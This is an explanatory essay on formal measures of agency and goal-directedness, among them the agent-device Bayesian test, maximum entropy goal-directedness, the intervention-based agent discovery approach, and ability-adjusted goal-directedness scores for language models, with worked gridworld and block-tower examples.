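An analyst who keeps adding variables to a reward needs a way to tell when the reward no longer explains a policy and only restates it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes scoring two descriptions of a system's behaviour, one as an agent that pursues a goal and the other as a device that maps inputs to outputs by a rule. Bayes' theorem turns the two scores into a probability that the system is an agent. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL did not include the device hypothesis.

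### Dennett's two stances

The two descriptions correspond to two of Daniel Dennett's stances for predicting behaviour. An observer taking the *physical stance* predicts what a system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. An observer taking the *intentional stance* treats the system as rational, works out what it would believe and want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. Orseau and colleagues leave aside Dennett's third stance, the design stance.

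"Agents and Devices" discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the path of a falling stone, while supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why that path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same thing. For a computer that plays a game well, it is much easier to suppose that it wants to win than to trace its circuits.

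### How the test works

The observer records a sequence of inputs x and outputs y. On the device side, she lists possible rules d, gives each a prior weight w_d, and averages the probabilities that the rules assign to the observed outputs:

M_d(y|x) = Σ_d w_d · d(y|x)

On the agent side, she lists possible goals u, works out how an agent with each goal would behave, and averages in the same way:

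M_g(y|x) = Σ_u w_u · π_u(y|x)

If she considers agents and devices equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y|x) / (M_d(y|x) + M_g(y|x))

Each average is the product of the probabilities that a description assigns to each move, given the moves before it. A description that can fit a move only after the move is known therefore doesn't get a higher average for fitting it.

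Orseau and colleagues tried the test in a gridworld with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta), where a triangle moves up, down, left or right. The experimenter chose the triangle's moves, so the experiments involved no trained policy.

A device in this world reacts only to its last move and the kind of cell ahead of it in that direction. The cell can be a wall, empty, or one of the four balloons, which makes 24 contexts and about 10^14 possible deterministic rules. The device mixture also covers partly random rules. It estimates move probabilities separately for each context. If the triangle has been in a context n times and chose a move k times, the mixture gives that move a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4) the next time the context occurs.

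Suppose the triangle repeats a four-move loop in open space for 24 steps, so it meets each of four contexts six times and always makes the same move in a given context. The probability of the six moves in one context is 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 × 6/9, or 1/84.

An agent in this world knows the map and wants to reach one of the four balloons, each with a prior weight of one quarter. The agent is *ε-greedy*, which means that it takes one of the best moves towards its balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Unlike a soft-optimal policy, it is as likely to make a serious mistake as a slight one. The observer doesn't know ε, so the test averages over all values from 0 to 1. Suppose the triangle makes 19 moves, each the only best move towards the red balloon. An agent that wants the red balloon would make those moves with an average probability of 1/20. Multiplying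 this by the prior weight of one quarter gives a contribution of 1/80 to the agent mixture. If one of the 19 moves were wrong, the contribution would fall to 1/4,560.

### Results in the gridworld

Orseau and colleagues report negative log-likelihoods, which are minus the natural logarithm of the probability each description gave to the observed moves. Lower values are better. The unit is the nat, and a value lower by d nats corresponds to odds of e^d to 1 in favor of that description. Guessing at random among four moves gives a value of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, per step.

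| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, over 250 million to 1 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps where 36 suffice | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

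The circling triangle is the clearest example of a device. The agent description does worse than random guessing, which has a loss of 34.7 nats over 25 steps, because the triangle keeps moving towards each balloon and then away again. In the second case, the gap of 6.85 nats gives odds of about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent, a probability of 99.9 per cent.

The detour shows that a system doesn't have to be efficient to count as an agent. If every wasted move took the triangle one cell further from the balloon, then 51 of its 66 moves brought it closer. A goal that predicts about three quarters of the moves is still better than rules limited to one cell ahead. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon compensates for the poor route. The odds are also higher than for the direct route, but they measure the strength of the evidence that the triangle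 is an agent, not how much of an agent it is. A longer path can provide more evidence.

The test gave the random walk a 92 per cent probability of being a device, although both descriptions fit it worse than random guessing, which would have had a log loss of 138.6 nats. The test only compares the descriptions on its list, so the most probable one may still fit poorly. An analyst should therefore compare both scores with a simple baseline before interpreting the result.

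Another triangle moved along the walls and turned whenever it met one. The test favoured the device description, in which a wall ahead triggers a turn, although an observer might say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls.

### An agent that changes its mind

In the last trajectory, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it, and went to the green one. The hypothesis that the triangle is an agent with a single fixed goal explains this path badly. It scored 92.14, worse than the device hypothesis at 64.49, so the odds were about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device.

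Orseau and colleagues then allowed the agent to change goals. At step t, it keeps its current goal with probability t/(t + 1), and otherwise draws a goal afresh. The score fell to 30.30, and the odds became about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent.

Allowing the agent to switch goals lengthens the description of its moves. If it never switches, the option adds at most ln(t + 1) nats, which is 3.9 nats after 50 steps. Each actual switch adds about ln(t + 1) + ln 4 nats, or 4.4 nats at step 20. That is a small addition if the switch explains the next 20 moves. But a system that changed goals at every step would take more nats to describe this way than by random guessing.

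### How the hypotheses determine the verdict

The verdict reversed although the triangle's path stayed the same, because the observer had more possible agents to consider. Adding a single goal can also reverse the verdict for the signal policy, which goes to A nine times in ten when the signal is on and to B nine times in ten when it is off. Suppose we observe 100 choices in exactly these proportions, 70 of them with the signal on. A device that reacts to the signal scores 36.9 and an agent that wants either A or B scores 66.2, so the odds favour the device by more than a trillion to 1. If we add the goal "be at A when the signal is on and at B when it is off", the agent's score becomes 36.2, and the odds favour an agent by about 2 to 1. The new goal only restates the policy's rule, but the test can't detect this, so the analyst has to exclude such goals or give them a low prior weight.

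The test is also limited to the goals on its list. "Avoid walls" was not on it, so the test could not identify the wall-following triangle as an agent with that goal. A longer list would cover more goals but give each one a lower prior probability. With 400 equally likely destinations instead of four, the odds in favor of an agent on the direct route to the magenta balloon would fall by a factor of up to 100, to about 9 to 1.

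The device class matters just as much. Orseau and colleagues' devices see one cell ahead and remember one move, so they can't follow the smell of a balloon or remember earlier turns. Their mixture also has to learn each context from scratch. Suppose the analyst's list included a specific rule, such as "keep going until you meet a wall, then turn left", and that rule reproduced the whole route to the magenta balloon. A prior weight of 1 in 80,000 on the rule would let the device beat the agent's score of 11.31. Whether such a simple rule exists depends on the layout, so an analyst can make the test more informative by choosing layouts in which simple rules fail.

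The equal prior on agents and devices matters less as evidence accumulates, but it can determine the result of a short trial. An observer who initially expected one system in a thousand to be an agent would put the odds of agency close to even after seeing the system take the direct route to the magenta balloon.

### Universal priors

Instead of choosing the lists by hand, the observer could include every rule a computer can carry out. Orseau and colleagues discuss Solomonoff's prior, which gives a weight of 2^−ℓ to a rule whose program is ℓ bits long. If the system follows one of these rules, the weighted mixture of them all soon predicts the system almost as well as that rule does.

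Evidence for an agent has a limit because "any computable rule" includes rules that plan. Let c be the length in bits of a program that works out the best action for any given goal. Writing the goal into this program turns an agent description into a device description that is only c bits longer. The device mixture is therefore at least 2^−c times the agent mixture, so the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2^c to 1, however long the observer watches and even if the system pursues its goal perfectly. If the planner took only 10 bits, the limit would be 1,024 to 1. A realistic planner takes far more, so the limit may be too high to matter in a short trial.

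Conversely, if the goals may be arbitrary, any device can be described as an agent with a degenerate reward, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's result on simplicity.

Orseau and colleagues suggest a *speed prior*, which also penalizes rules that take a long time to compute. It penalizes a device that imitates an agent for the time it spends planning, but it doesn't penalize the agent description for planning, and they warn that everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest giving a goal of length ℓ a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ, which makes the weight of a 10-bit goal 1,024 times smaller. This counteracts the bias toward agents, but nothing in the theory determines how large the correction should be, so the choice of prior still affects the result.

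### AlphaGo's policy network

Orseau and colleagues argue that a purely reactive system can give us strong reason to take the intentional stance. Their example is the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network takes in a position and returns move probabilities, and it can play at a high level without the search through possible continuations that the full program used. To describe the network as a device, we would mostly have to list a large number of apparently arbitrary weights, while the goal of winning at Go can be stated very briefly.

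This argument is informal, and they did not run the test on AlphaGo. A verdict of "agent" would support only the prediction claim, because the network doesn't compare the outcomes of different moves when it plays without search.

The comparison also depends on how much behaviour the observer has seen. Suppose the weights take 50 million bits to write down and predict every move exactly, while the goal leaves an average of one bit of uncertainty per move. The goal gives the shorter total description for the first 50 million moves. After that, the weights give the shorter one, because they also predict the network's mistakes. Under a description-length prior, any imperfect player that follows an exact rule will eventually look like a device, unless its rule can be restated as one of the candidate goals.

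To predict behavior from a goal, an observer also needs the skill to work out which actions serve it. A beginner at Go who knows that AlphaGo's goal is to win would still predict its next move badly, while a stronger program might predict it well. Orseau and colleagues allow the priors to depend on the observer's knowledge and computing power, which is why their title calls the definition of agency "relative."

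### Goals and beliefs that fit every system

Simon McGregor, who co-developed the test, later worked on a result that challenges it. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) describes a system only by how its outputs depend on its past inputs and outputs. An observer attributes to the system an imagined environment and an event that counts as success. The attribution fits if the system's behaviour maximizes the probability that success happens at least once in that environment. The imagined environment represents what the system believes, so it may differ from the real one. This gives the observer even more freedom than IRL, which usually treats the environment as known.

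Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. McGregor and colleagues also prove that a policy is the unique best one for some combination of goal and beliefs if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, the observer can imagine an environment where a single departure from it makes success impossible. For example, a mouse that always turns left could believe that one right turn would lock the cheese away forever. A random policy can't be uniquely best, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal, each of those policies does equally well.

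Watching whether the attributed beliefs develop sensibly over time doesn't help distinguish an agent from a device. McGregor and colleagues prove that if an attribution fits now, an updated version of it will fit at the next step. The update follows Bayes' theorem, except that the system must also assume it has not yet succeeded. One success is enough, so its remaining choices matter only if it hasn't already succeeded.

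They call the theorem on deterministic policies "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and cite the Bayesian test as an approach that has to overcome it. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) go further in the formal companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, and question whether agents and non-agents can in principle be told apart this way. The theorem rules out a test that accepts any goal and any beliefs. It doesn't contradict the balloon results, because that test considered only a short list of goals and agents that knew the map. The test can tell agents from devices only because of these restrictions, so the analyst has to justify them.

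McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework shows only which attributions are consistent, and can't yet be used to express Dennett's point that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. They suspect that limits on a system's abilities will be part of the explanation. Such limits can change which behaviour looks rational. Suppose a driver must leave the motorway at the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether she has passed the first. If she always turns off, she leaves too early, and if she never does, she misses both exits. Her best policy is to turn off with probability one half at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. This random policy is the unique best one among policies without memory, but it could never be uniquely best for someone with a memory.

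### Looking inside the system

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, replace the comparison of predictions with a check on the system's internal states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent gets only signals about the true state and must act on its beliefs. Biehl and Virgo ask whether an observer can assign a belief to every internal state so that the belief changes as Bayes' theorem requires when an input changes the internal state, and the output is always the best action for the current belief and some reward.

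One example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1. It gives one output when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is higher, and each input changes the number according to a fixed formula. An observer can interpret the number as the probability that a hidden variable has the first of two values. Under this interpretation, the machine updates the probability correctly and acts optimally in a planning problem from the 1970s.

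This test seems to come closer to the mechanism claim, because it constrains what happens inside the system. But without limits on the beliefs and rewards, it excludes very little. An observer can say that any machine that moves from state to state by a fixed rule believes in a hidden variable that always mirrors its own internal state, and gets one point for whatever output it produces. The machine then meets both conditions, but the reward is degenerate, as before, and so is the belief. An informative test would require the beliefs to be about something in the world, such as where the cheese is.

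The check can also be too strict. It requires exact Bayesian updating, so a trained network that tracks the cheese's position only approximately would fail it under any sensible interpretation. Biehl and Virgo chose exact updating to keep the definition precise, and don't present it as realistic for living organisms.

### Frame-dependence

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that no measurement of agency can avoid such choices. The paper starts from a common account in which an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. It argues that an observer can judge each of these four properties only after making some further commitment, and it calls the set of commitments a *reference frame*.

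The simplest case is the boundary between the agent and its environment. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it. For a neural network that chooses actions, the boundary might include all the layers and the random number generator, or only the last few layers. With the narrower boundary, the earlier layers become part of the environment, so the Bayesian test compares different inputs and outputs.

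Whether a system causes its own actions depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model. A broken thermostat that always heats a room to 20 degrees can be described as having that goal. Whether a fixed policy is adaptive also depends on the definition, because its action changes when its input changes, but it always responds to the same input in the same way.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of reference frames, and a proof, to later work. The argument shows that a verdict needs a stated frame, but it doesn't follow that all frames are equally good. Once the observer fixes the boundary, goals, devices and priors, the test gives one answer that other people can check. Some answers may also stay the same across many frames. The circling triangle would remain a device for most short lists of destinations, whereas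 the triangle that seemed to change its mind was a device or an agent depending on one assumption. An analyst can run the test with several lists of goals and several device classes, and report how much the verdict depends on the frame.

### Uses on trained networks

As of early December 2026, no published work seems to have applied this test to a large trained network. The closest follow-up is *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), which notes that Orseau and colleagues tried their test only in small gridworlds. Xu and Rivera compare two ways of generating a policy: drawing a random reward and finding a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for it, and drawing a policy at random. A policy's score is its probability under the first procedure divided by its probability under the second. A world with 10 states and 4 actions has about a million deterministic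 policies, so a random draw produces any given one about one time in a million. If random rewards lead to that policy one time in a thousand, its score is about 1,000.

The random policies are a weak substitute for devices. A uniform draw is no more likely to produce a simple habit like "always turn left" than any arbitrary table of actions. A high score may therefore show only that a policy isn't random. Xu and Rivera themselves describe the device mixture in the earlier test as more elegant.

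To avoid calculating the ratio directly, they train a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The classifier worked in small worlds, where the most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state forever. In a larger taxi simulation, they trained a related classifier to separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones. They then changed 70 to 80 actions at random in trained policies, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifier rated these damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals.

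They also fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, some on every token of the training text and others on only one or ten random tokens per sequence. They then trained a classifier on the models' internal activations, and it could separate the groups even on a different set of mathematics problems. This shows that the activations contain information about how densely the training signal covered the text. The experiment doesn't test whether either kind of model is better described as an agent or as a device.

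*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing rules against goals. Its method, ROTE, uses a language model to write short Python programs that could explain the behaviour observed so far, then weighs them by Bayesian inference. The paper compares ROTE with a method that infers beliefs and goals, a network that copies actions, and a language model that predicts the next action directly. The tests used a gridworld and a household simulator in which language models controlled a robot assistant. ROTE was up to 50 per cent more accurate than the alternatives.

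The result suggests that short scripts can predict some language model agents well. It is weaker evidence that those agents are devices, because a Python program can contain a goal and a search for it. Some of the gridworld agents used search, for example to find all the green blocks. One script that ROTE inferred described bringing toys to chairs, which could equally well be a goal. To turn the method into an agent-device test, an analyst would have to sort the programs into those that plan and those that don't, then compare the total probability of each group.

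Other researchers have fitted only the agent model. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted a reward-like value function to the moves of gpt-oss-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, in a gridworld with a key and a locked door. The fitted values predicted 45.2 per cent of held-out moves when the model reasoned first, and 29.2 per cent when it had to answer without reasoning. Guessing among the four moves would be right 25 per cent of the time. Without a device model for comparison, we can't tell whether 45.2 per cent is good evidence for an objective, since a rule based on the neighbouring cells might predict more of the moves.

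Choosing the goals would be harder for language models than for animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that we can predict a dog's behaviour near unattended food because we know what dogs want, but it expresses more doubt about which drives, if any, language models have. There is also no clear line between what a model does and what it says in conversation, so it is hard to decide which outputs count as actions.

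A gridworld avoids much of this difficulty, and existing experiments contain behaviour that the test could examine. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found that gpt-oss-20b picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and that 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. An agent description could include a small reward for the key, while a device description could include a habit of stepping towards any nearby key. The two would predict different moves if the experimenters put the key behind a wall, so that reaching it required first stepping away from it.

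## Can the degree of goal pursuit be measured?

The agent-device test gives the probability that a system is an agent, but it doesn't measure whether a policy pursues a goal consistently, carelessly or only some of the time. MacDermott and colleagues propose measuring this with *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which is how much better an observer can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a certain reward than by guessing at random. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that best fits the policy, and MEG measures how good that fit is.

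### How MEG works

A clumsy policy can pursue a goal too, so the observer has to allow for every level of skill. For each expected return that some policy could achieve, she takes the most random policy that achieves it. This policy assumes nothing about the behaviour except that it earns that much reward. In a Markov decision process, these are exactly the soft-optimal policies π_β, with a different β for each level of return. The MEG of an observed policy π for a reward R is

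MEG_R(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t|s_t) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here n is the number of available actions, and E_π is the average over the situations and actions that the observed policy produces. The first logarithm scores the soft-optimal prediction, and the second scores a uniform guess.

For the mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, the best prediction uses β = ln 2, which matches that probability. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. A uniform guess scores ln ½, or −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best prediction is perfect and scores 0, so its MEG is 0.69.

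In larger problems, a computer finds the best β by repeating a few steps:

1. Start with any β.
2. Work backwards from the last time step to find the soft-optimal policy for that β.
3. Compare the expected return of the observed policy with that of the soft-optimal policy.
4. Raise β in proportion to the difference if the observed policy earns more, or lower it if the observed policy earns less.
5. Stop when the two returns match, and calculate the score.

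The 0.8 mouse earns 0.6 on average. Starting from β = 0 with a step size of 1, the algorithm moves to 0.60, then 0.66, then 0.68, and approaches log 2, which is about 0.69. The score has only one peak as β varies, so the search can't get stuck at a lower one. The algorithm requires the analyst to run other policies in the environment, because recordings of the observed policy don't show what those policies would earn.

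If the analyst doesn't know the reward, she can take the highest MEG over a class of rewards. MacDermott and colleagues represent the reward with a neural network and adjust its weights along with β. This search can stop short of the maximum, so the result is only a lower bound on it.

### What the score guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues prove three main properties. The first is that MEG stays the same when a reward is multiplied by any number other than zero or has a constant added to it. This would not hold if β were fixed at 1. For the perfect mouse, the average log-probability would be −0.13 with rewards of +1 and −1, but −0.018 with rewards of +2 and −2, although both rewards represent the same preference. MEG removes this difference because the best β halves when the reward doubles. Since the multiplier may be negative, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also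 scores 0.19. To separate pursuit from avoidance, an analyst can give a negative sign to the score of any policy that earns less reward than random behaviour.

MEG is never below zero, and a policy that chooses uniformly at random scores zero. The maximum score is ln n per decision, which a policy reaches if it is the only optimal policy for the reward. The maximum therefore grows with the number of decisions, so raw scores from long and short tasks can't be compared. This growth makes sense if MEG measures evidence. If the 0.8 mouse gets the cheese in exactly eight trials out of ten, the soft-optimal prediction beats the uniform guess by about 7 to 1. For a perfect mouse, ten trials give odds of 1,024 to 1.

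The third property is that a policy scores zero for any reward that its actions cannot affect, as a mouse would for a reward that depends only on sunshine. Every policy then has the same expected return, and the most random policy with that return chooses actions uniformly, so knowing the reward doesn't help predict the policy's actions.

Suppose the mouse's moves affect whether it eats only through its final position. A further theorem shows that some reward on that position must then give the mouse at least as high a score as any reward on eating. An analyst can therefore find evidence of a distant goal by looking at nearer outcomes, but she can't conclude from a high score that the policy ultimately pursues the nearer outcome.

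None of these properties shows whether a reward predicts behaviour better than a habit does. MEG's baseline is a uniform guess, so a mouse that only steps towards the stronger smell gets the full 0.69 for cheese on the open grid. A high MEG shows that the behaviour is unlikely to be random with respect to the reward. To support the prediction claim, the reward must also predict the policy's behaviour better than a direct description of its habits does, in a comparison that includes new situations.

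### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each move, there is a 30 per cent chance that wind pushes it one square further up than it intended. The reward is +10 for the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square. The researchers calculated MEG for this reward function and for the one that gave the highest MEG among those a small neural network could find, with rewards depending only on the square.

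One experiment made the policy worse by replacing some of its moves with random ones. With one move in ten random, MEG was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best reward found. With half the moves random, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9, and with nine in ten random both were close to zero.

The score of 2.4 is surprisingly low for a policy that mostly makes the best move, since the optimal policy scores 37.8. This is probably because a soft-optimal policy hardly ever makes a disastrous mistake, while random moves near a cliff are often disastrous. Only a low β fits those mistakes, and a low β also predicts the good moves poorly. The neural network can represent a reward that penalizes the same mistakes less. A policy that pursues a known reward may therefore still get a low score for that reward because the model of errors is wrong.

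The other experiment made the task easier by extending the goal to as many as four squares, and measured an optimal policy for each version:

| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When the goal covers more squares, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal. The score for the true reward falls by about half as the goal grows, apart from a small rise at the end. The other score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A reward for those squares alone predicts the policy's path more precisely than the true reward does, and fewer policies would do well on it.

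In the one-square version, the reward found by the search scored slightly lower than the true reward, which suggests the search missed the best answer. In the other versions, the reward that best explained the policy was narrower than the one the policy was optimal for. The two rewards would lead to different predictions if someone blocked the nearest goal squares, but MEG is higher for the narrower one because it counts only the situations the policy encountered.

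### The choice of variables

Before calculating MEG, the analyst has to choose which variables the reward may depend on. If it may depend on the policy's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because a reward can be defined for doing exactly what that policy does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore exclude actions from the reward, and they warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

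The score depends heavily on which rewards are considered. A mouse that always turns left scores 0.69 for rewards on its own moves, the same as the perfect cheese-seeker. But it scores zero for rewards on getting the cheese, because it finds the cheese half the time, as a random mouse would.

Leaving out a variable can cause the opposite error. Some agents receive an instruction as part of their input, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that the reward must then be able to depend on it. Otherwise, an agent that fetches whatever colour of ball it is told to fetch would seem to have no preference among balls. But allowing this also makes a triggered habit look like a goal. If a signal is on 70 per cent of the time, the policy that goes to A when it is on and to B when it is off scores 0.05 when the reward depends only on the destination, and 0.37 when the reward can also depend on the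 signal. The formula gives the same score whether the signal is an instruction the policy follows or a trigger for two unrelated habits, so the analyst needs other evidence to tell which it is.

MacDermott and colleagues accept that the score depends heavily on which variables the analyst chooses, and they interpret it as the evidence of goal pursuit that a particular set of variables provides. A low score may mean only that the analyst didn't measure what the policy was pursuing.

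### The mix of situations

MEG also depends on how often each situation occurs. The signal policy's score for destinations falls from 0.05 to zero if the signal is on half the time, and rises to 0.37 if it is always on. In longer tasks, the policy's own choices affect how often each situation occurs. Two mice might behave identically in every room of a house but turn different ways at the front door. One enters a room where both would walk straight to the cheese, and the other enters a room where both would wander at random. Their scores can be arbitrarily far apart, depending on how long they stay, even though their policies differ in only one choice.

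More data from the same situations may not help to predict behaviour in others. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies what an observer can predict about an AI system's decisions after an intervention changes its environment, assuming the system acts on an internal model of the world. It gives a condition under which the observer can rule out some of the system's possible decisions. When the condition fails, two different internal models fit everything the system has done so far but make different actions optimal after the change. In one example, about a medical AI, the observed behaviour gives some information about which treatment the system would prefer, but not enough to rule out either.

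### Changing what actions do

Another approach, from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares, and the cheese is on the right square 90 per cent of the time. The ice carries the mouse in the direction it chooses 75 per cent of the time and in the opposite direction otherwise. The mouse therefore gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time if it chooses right and 30 per cent if it chooses left. If experimenters change the ice so that it usually carries the mouse the opposite way, and let the mouse discover this over repeated trials, a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left.

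The experimenters can also test whether the mouse wants to be in a certain place or only goes there to get the cheese. They make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese, then change the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, it was going there only for the cheese.

This definition excludes systems that are optimal by accident. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size, so it isn't an agent. MEG does not exclude such systems. If an analyst treated the rock's size as its decision, with ten possible sizes of which only one blocks the pipe, the rock would get the maximum score of ln 10.

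Most policies trained by reinforcement learning would change only if somebody retrained them, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that under this definition a trained policy is generally not an agent, while the training process is. They likewise conclude that a thermostat is not an agent, but the process of designing it is. If someone had converted the heater into a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold, whereas the designers would have built the thermostat differently had they known. On this view, much of a simple system's goal-directedness belongs to the process that created it.

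A network with fixed weights could still pass if it were given information about the change as input. A language model told that a game's controls are reversed may press the opposite buttons, and a policy with memory may discover the reversal on its own. Experimenters therefore need to tell the network about the change, or give it a chance to notice, before they count its failure to adapt as evidence against an objective.

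Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents and their goals correctly if agents respond optimally to every change, so the proof doesn't cover a network that adapts only partly. The result also depends on which variables the analyst includes. If she leaves the cheese out of the model, the procedure will identify the mouse's position as its goal. MacDermott and colleagues add that the procedure gives a yes-or-no answer, and that it can find an agent under one description of a situation but not under an equivalent one. They suggest calculating MEG on data from changed environments, which would combine a graded score with protection against accidents, but leave this to future work.

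### Allowing for limited ability

Both approaches can confuse a weak goal with a lack of skill. A mouse with a poor sense of smell may get the cheese only 60 per cent of the time however much it wants it. Arghal and colleagues make this objection to behavioural measures, and supplement theirs by probing a language model's internal activations. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure ability separately and ask how much of it a model uses. Their score is

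GD = (actual return − random return) / (return at full ability − random return)

A score of 1 means that the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does badly.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each one any number of times, with a typical error of 10 per cent. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of a block, and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks with the highest estimated heights. With four blocks, two chosen at random have an average combined height of 15 cm, and the tallest two average 17 cm. The model's score is its improvement over random choice divided by the simulated builder's improvement. If the simulated builder's towers average 16.8 cm and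 the model's average 16.2 cm, the score is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Besides the tower task, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build such towers despite random disturbances, and do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their results were too uncertain to rule out a full score. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

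The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. This order differed from a ranking by ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers to order but did no better than other models when building was part of a larger task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it didn't reach its estimated ability.

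Models often do worse in long conversations, so the researchers tested whether conversation length might explain the results. They led the Gemini models through the same subtasks within one conversation, and all except Gemini 1.5 Flash generally did better than when they had to organize the whole task themselves. In the logs, the models nearly always had the right plan, so the results probably weren't caused by not knowing how to combine the subtasks. The results may not hold for later models, and they exclude reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses.

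A low score doesn't show that a model has no coherent objective, because the test covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measurement. Such a model could still be maximizing a single reward that rises with the tower's height and includes a small penalty for each step. An analyst could test this by estimating the penalty from the measuring task and using it to predict how many measurements the model takes before building. If she needed a different penalty for every task, the reward would only describe the model's habits.

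### Objections to any such measurement

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Several of their objections use variations on the example of a mouse and its cheese.

In Rajcic and Søgaard's simplest example, the grid contains no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so random wandering looks the same as a search for cheese. They argue that any agent would therefore count as pursuing anything beyond its influence. But by the zero-influence result, such a mouse has a MEG of zero for cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in that grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is correct, but it is a problem only if MEG is supposed to measure how much the mouse wants cheese. Zero is the right score if MEG measures evidence. A mouse that systematically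 sniffs every corner of the empty grid may well want cheese, and an analyst could detect the search by allowing rewards for visiting new squares.

Replacing the mouse with a stone makes no difference, as Rajcic and Søgaard accept. The stone has only one possible action, so its maximum score is ln 1, or zero.

They are less sure about a mouse next to a black hole that swallows it whichever way it goes. The zero-influence theorem requires that the mouse's move have no causal path to the outcome, and an analyst could draw one from the move to the mouse's position to the black hole. But MEG is zero by definition even without the theorem, because every policy ends in the black hole and earns the same return, so the comparison set contains only the uniform policy.

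The problem of granularity is harder. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it, or relief from hunger, and Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy it. MEG gives the same score to all descriptions that predict the same moves in the situations observed. An experimenter can separate some of them, for example by offering a different cheese or feeding the mouse first, but never all of them, because she can always add another detail to a goal. This is the familiar problem that many rewards fit the same behaviour, and it rules out a final answer about exactly what the mouse wants. It matters less for prediction, because two descriptions that always predict the same moves are equally useful.

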